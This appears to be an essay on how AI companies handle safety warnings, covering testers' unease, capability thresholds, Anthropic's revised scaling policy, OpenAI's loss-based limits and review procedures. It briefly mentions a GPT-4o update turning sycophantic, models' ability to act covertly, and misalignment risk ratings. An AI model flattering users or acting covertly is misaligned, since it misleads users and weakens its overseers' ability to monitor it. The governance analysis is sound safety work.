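People mainly tell stories about unease that turned out to be right, because when it is wrong there is usually nothing to write about. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are dangerous, and its staff feel uneasy about half of the dangerous ones and a tenth of the safe ones. Their unease will be right 10 times and wrong 98 times. Someone who heard only about the 10 correct worries would think that unease was always right, when it was right about 9% of the time.

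Unease would still be useful in this example, because it raises the estimated probability of danger from 2% to 9%. That may well justify a quick check but would seldom justify cancelling a project. The stories also leave out the 10 dangerous decisions that nobody felt uneasy about. If one of those ends in disaster, people will probably say that nobody could have predicted it.

Investigators can also find a worried employee after almost any disaster. If each of 100 employees independently has a 2% chance of voicing a baseless worry about a particular project, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A warning is therefore stronger evidence if it was specific and if someone recorded it before the outcome was known.

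Boisjoly's warnings pass this test. In July 1985 he wrote to Lund that a failure of this kind of joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and on the night before the launch he argued that the cold made it more likely. The comments from OpenAI's testers do less well, because almost any flaw could make a model feel "slightly off", and the company connected the comments with sycophancy only after users had complained.

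Even the record of a single decision can be selective. Fifteen working engineers took part in the Challenger call, but the commission's public hearings included only the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, but some of his colleagues later said they supported the decision. Evidently, experience with the boosters did not make everyone uneasy.

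The studies of hiring managers and Flemish doctors avoid this problem because they include mistaken hunches as well as correct ones. An AI lab could keep a similar record by having testers write down before each release what bothered them and how much. Someone would later record whether they were right, including for the releases that went well. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, too few to measure how reliable its testers were. But five records could have shown whether the testers felt uneasy about every update or only about this one.

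## Should the response to a warning be fixed in advance?

AI companies should fix part of their response to a warning in advance, including who examines the warning and what is required to lift it. But test scores are rarely clear enough to be the only basis for a release decision. Anthropic promised fixed responses in 2023 and gave up much of that approach in February 2026. Nine months later, OpenAI's leaders proposed a new kind of fixed limit.

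### Why decide before the reading arrives

A threshold set months before a test can't depend on what the test shows. When a launch date is close or a rival has just released a model, the managers who interpret a warning know what they would lose by delaying, and a harmless explanation becomes more attractive. The Macondo crew had no written standard for a failed pressure test, so they had to decide what counted as failure after seeing the gauge readings.

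A threshold also settles who has the burden of proof. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers ended up trying to prove that the rocket would fail. If NASA had already agreed not to launch in such cold without proof that it was safe, the managers who wanted to launch would have had to provide that proof.

Staff can prepare for a threshold they know about. Anthropic says its original policy led it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, because it had promised to have strong protections ready for more capable models.

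Outsiders can also check whether a company kept a specific promise more easily than whether it used good judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), notes that a California law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework. What counts as a violation is unclear, and a violation will be harder to establish if the framework promises very little.

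### Why thresholds go wrong

A test may not show which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high.

The threshold may also be in the wrong place. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger protections for a model that reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and operate without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this level did not justify those protections, and made it a checkpoint that prompts more testing. In the same update, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss new risks, and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

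A fixed number also gives people a reason to stay just below it, which they can do without cheating. If two ways of running a test are both defensible, a team can choose the one that gives the lower score. It can also stop looking for better instructions once the score is comfortably low.

A harsh automatic response can make people less honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it would halt a company's work for a year, almost everyone there has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. They have much less reason to do so if crossing it only starts a two-day review.

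### If-then commitments and what replaced them

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The 2023 policy relied on if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level. The policy described the first sets in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined.

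Anthropic also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But in February 2026 Anthropic concluded that ambiguous test results made a weak case for action across the industry, and that governments had moved slowly.

A single company might also have been unable to provide some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

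The February policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Capability thresholds remain, but crossing one no longer triggers a fixed list of controls. Instead, the company assesses overall risk in its risk reports, considering what its models can do, how they behave and how well its safeguards work. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

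A few if-then commitments remain, and they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic describes three situations in the version of the policy that took effect in July, where "highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research.

| If | Then Anthropic will |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
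| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match for similar effort | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for, and commercial pressure would be strongest then. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but the people under that pressure would be the ones deciding.

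GovAI thinks that, on balance, a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points are reasonable. A promise that management would abandon under pressure offers little protection, but replacing it with a weaker promise does not reduce the original danger.

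Other companies had left themselves wide discretion even before Anthropic's change. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own.

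### A rating raised because of doubt

An overall assessment can show small increases in risk that a pass-or-fail threshold can't. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February. In April it called the risk "very low, but higher than" before, and in August it raised the rating to "low".

In August Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would cause little catastrophic harm, and that its safeguards would prevent much of the harm from problems it had missed. Mowshowitz says these claims still supported "very low", and that the company chose "low" only because it was uncertain.

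It can be reasonable to change a conclusion without changing the argument, because doubts about the argument can matter more than the number it produces. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it has a serious flaw. Someone who is 99% sure the argument is sound should put the overall chance at about 2 in 10,000, while someone who is 90% sure should put it at about 11 in 10,000, more than five times as high.

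The cybersecurity incidents gave Anthropic good reason to become less sure. Even Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the company's claims, thinks the uncertainty alone would justify "low".

The new rating's effect is harder to see. The policy specifies no action for a move from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release its more capable internal model but was not slowing development broadly. The lack of automatic consequences may have made the doubt easier to admit, but it also meant that the admission committed the company to very little.

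### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed returning to fixed limits, this time shared between companies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

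The suggested yardstick comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 6. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is about 2.1 for the first model and 1.8 for the second.

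Pachocki reasons that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. OpenAI published its own measurements, although they help competitors see where it stands.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the limits, based on loss and other measurements, which each company would agree not to pass until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but argued that loss is an incomplete measure and easy to game.

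Loss is an incomplete measure because it describes a model before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A company that had reached the limit could keep its loss steady and make its models more capable by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a limit on loss would push companies to do this.

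Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a member of METR who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

Loss can keep registering improvements after models have passed every task in a capability test, but it is an indirect measure of danger. Crossing a limit on loss would be a good reason to examine a model closely, but not crossing it would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

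The other half of the proposal may be harder to agree on. Companies can calculate loss to several decimal places, but they have no comparable number for how well they understand or monitor their models. A precise limit could just move the argument from whether a model is too capable to whether the monitoring is good enough.

### What a company can fix in advance

A company can commit to a procedure for responding to warnings, as a middle option between an automatic response and complete discretion. The procedure leaves the final decision open but makes it harder to explain a warning away without anyone noticing.

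A company can leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the level it is worried about. Suppose it tests every six months and wants new safeguards in place before any model can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every three months, it could grow fourfold between tests. If the true length might also be 1.5 times the measured length, the company should act when a test shows 40 ÷ (4 × 1.5), or about 7 hours. If the length doubles only every seven months, the threshold rises to about 15 hours.

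METR's data have supported both rates of growth over different periods, so the right margin is uncertain. Anthropic dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer in 2024 because the science of testing could not justify a precise figure. That is a fair criticism of the number six, but it also applies to a margin of zero, which is the figure most likely to be too small.

Anyone who overrides a warning can write down the reading, the reason for discounting it, and what they expect to see if that reason is correct. For example, a manager who blames a high score on leaked answers can predict that the score will fall once testers replace the questions. Over time, the company can count how often each kind of reason turns out to be right, much as the hiring study did with managers' exceptions.

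Similarly, Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in earlier reports, and to review decisions to use powerful models internally between reports. But these accounts are written after people know how things turned out, and a reason written before the decision is harder to improve in hindsight.

The people responsible for a release will be blamed for a delay, so someone else should judge whether their reasons for discounting a warning are good enough. That reviewer needs access to the underlying evidence and the power to send the decision back before the release, because a later review can at most improve future decisions.

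*Raising and lowering an alarm should follow separate rules.* When the first response is only a closer look, one credible warning should be enough to start it, just as either a high score or a worried person can start a hospital review. Lowering the alarm should require evidence about whatever raised it. Anthropic's rating rose partly because its audits had missed a kind of behaviour, so it should not return to "very low" just because a few months pass without another incident. A new audit that reliably catches that behaviour in models known to have it would be better evidence.

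The same principle applies to the thresholds themselves. On 26 May 2026, shortly before it assessed Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. It said the change was meant to track the threat more accurately, which may well be right. But Mowshowitz argues that companies should need much better reasons to loosen a rule, especially when a pending decision depends on it, and should sometimes accept real losses to keep to a rule they now consider mistaken. He adds that companies would never write strict rules if they could not relax them later.

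Under Anthropic's policy, the board must approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whether the change makes the rules stricter or looser. The company could add a rule that a looser threshold does not apply to any model it has already begun to assess.

If alarms are easy to raise and hard to lower, every doubt can lead to months of restrictions. Staff may then hesitate to report doubts, and old alarms may pile up until people stop taking them seriously. A small first response and a fixed date for reconsidering it would reduce both problems.

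### Who may challenge management?

When Stelling and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of 12 AI companies, most of the frameworks left it unclear who had the final say on going ahead or who could veto it. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and three other companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff outside the team concerned check its work.

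Governance was also where companies had the most to learn from one another. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice in use for each criterion would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies in other industries already know how to appoint risk officers and set up audits, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, companies don't have to wait for better tests before giving someone the power to object.

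The review covers only what companies had published. A company may have a strong safety team despite a vague framework, or may ignore a detailed one. The scores involve some subjective judgement and predate Anthropic's 2026 changes.

Anthropic now gives staff several ways to object. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, and internal reviewers look for weaknesses in a draft before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to that officer, and the policy forbids retaliation against those who do.

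Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. The Trust must approve the reviewer and can request a review at any time. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so a mistake in that decision could also remove the requirement for an outsider to check it.

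Timing limits what these reviewers can do. Under the standard process, they receive the report at about the time the board does, after the executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Claude Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months when METR published its criticisms of the February report. Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing outside reviews before the board's review.

### Turning unease into an objection

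A chief executive who approves a release can't repeat every test or read every transcript, so has to trust other people's work. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the decision maker make that trust explicit in a personal statement. The statement covers the system, the argument that it is safe, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each part, the decision maker states whether they understand it directly or are relying on someone else.

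Decision makers can rely on someone else if their reliance is what the paper calls *warranted deference*, which requires them to understand the evidence's role in the argument and give good reasons to trust the people who produced it. "The virology team says the model is safe" would not be enough. A decision maker might do better by explaining that the argument depends on a low test score, that the testers had detected the same ability in a model known to have it, and that a second team had checked how they ran the test.

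The decision maker also lists what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. An executive may not need to know how a grading program works if other evidence confirms its results. If the case depends entirely on that program, the executive has to learn more, find good grounds to trust someone who understands it, or decline to decide.

In the process Barrett and colleagues propose, a decision maker who feels that something is wrong must start a directed search for the cause, such as an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that someone has played down. The paper suggests questions to ask, including whether doubts stated in one part of the safety argument are left out of its conclusion. If the unease goes away, the decision maker records it as resolved. If it persists, it becomes a formal objection to the safety argument.

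OpenAI's testers could have used such a rule in April 2025, when they felt that a GPT-4o update was slightly off. The company would have had to look for the cause, and then answer the testers' objection if the feeling remained, even without proof that the model was sycophantic.

The rule gives no similar role to a feeling that all is well. This makes sense for someone reviewing a safety argument, because a polished document can reassure a reader whether or not it is correct.

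It is less clear when an investigation has gone on long enough. An anxious executive might stay uneasy after a thorough search finds nothing, while a confident one might be reassured by a brief conversation. A company can treat unexplained unease as an objection without making it a veto, but it still needs to decide how much weight to give the unease and who can end the investigation.

The method has not been tested on real decision makers. Over 12 weeks, a team of four applied it to an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Team members played the safety expert and the executive. They could not make a good case for the original plan, so they narrowed it and added controls. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. Writing the personal statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding,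 even though they had worked on the safety argument.

The team also devised tests of whether an executive understands a case. In one, the executive has to defend the case without help from AI. In another, they have to find the flaw in a plausible argument written by a machine. Nobody has taken these tests yet, so the trial shows that people can fill in the documents, but not that the documents lead to better decisions. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how a chief executive could justify trusting a technology chief who trusts a head of research who trusts the safety engineers.
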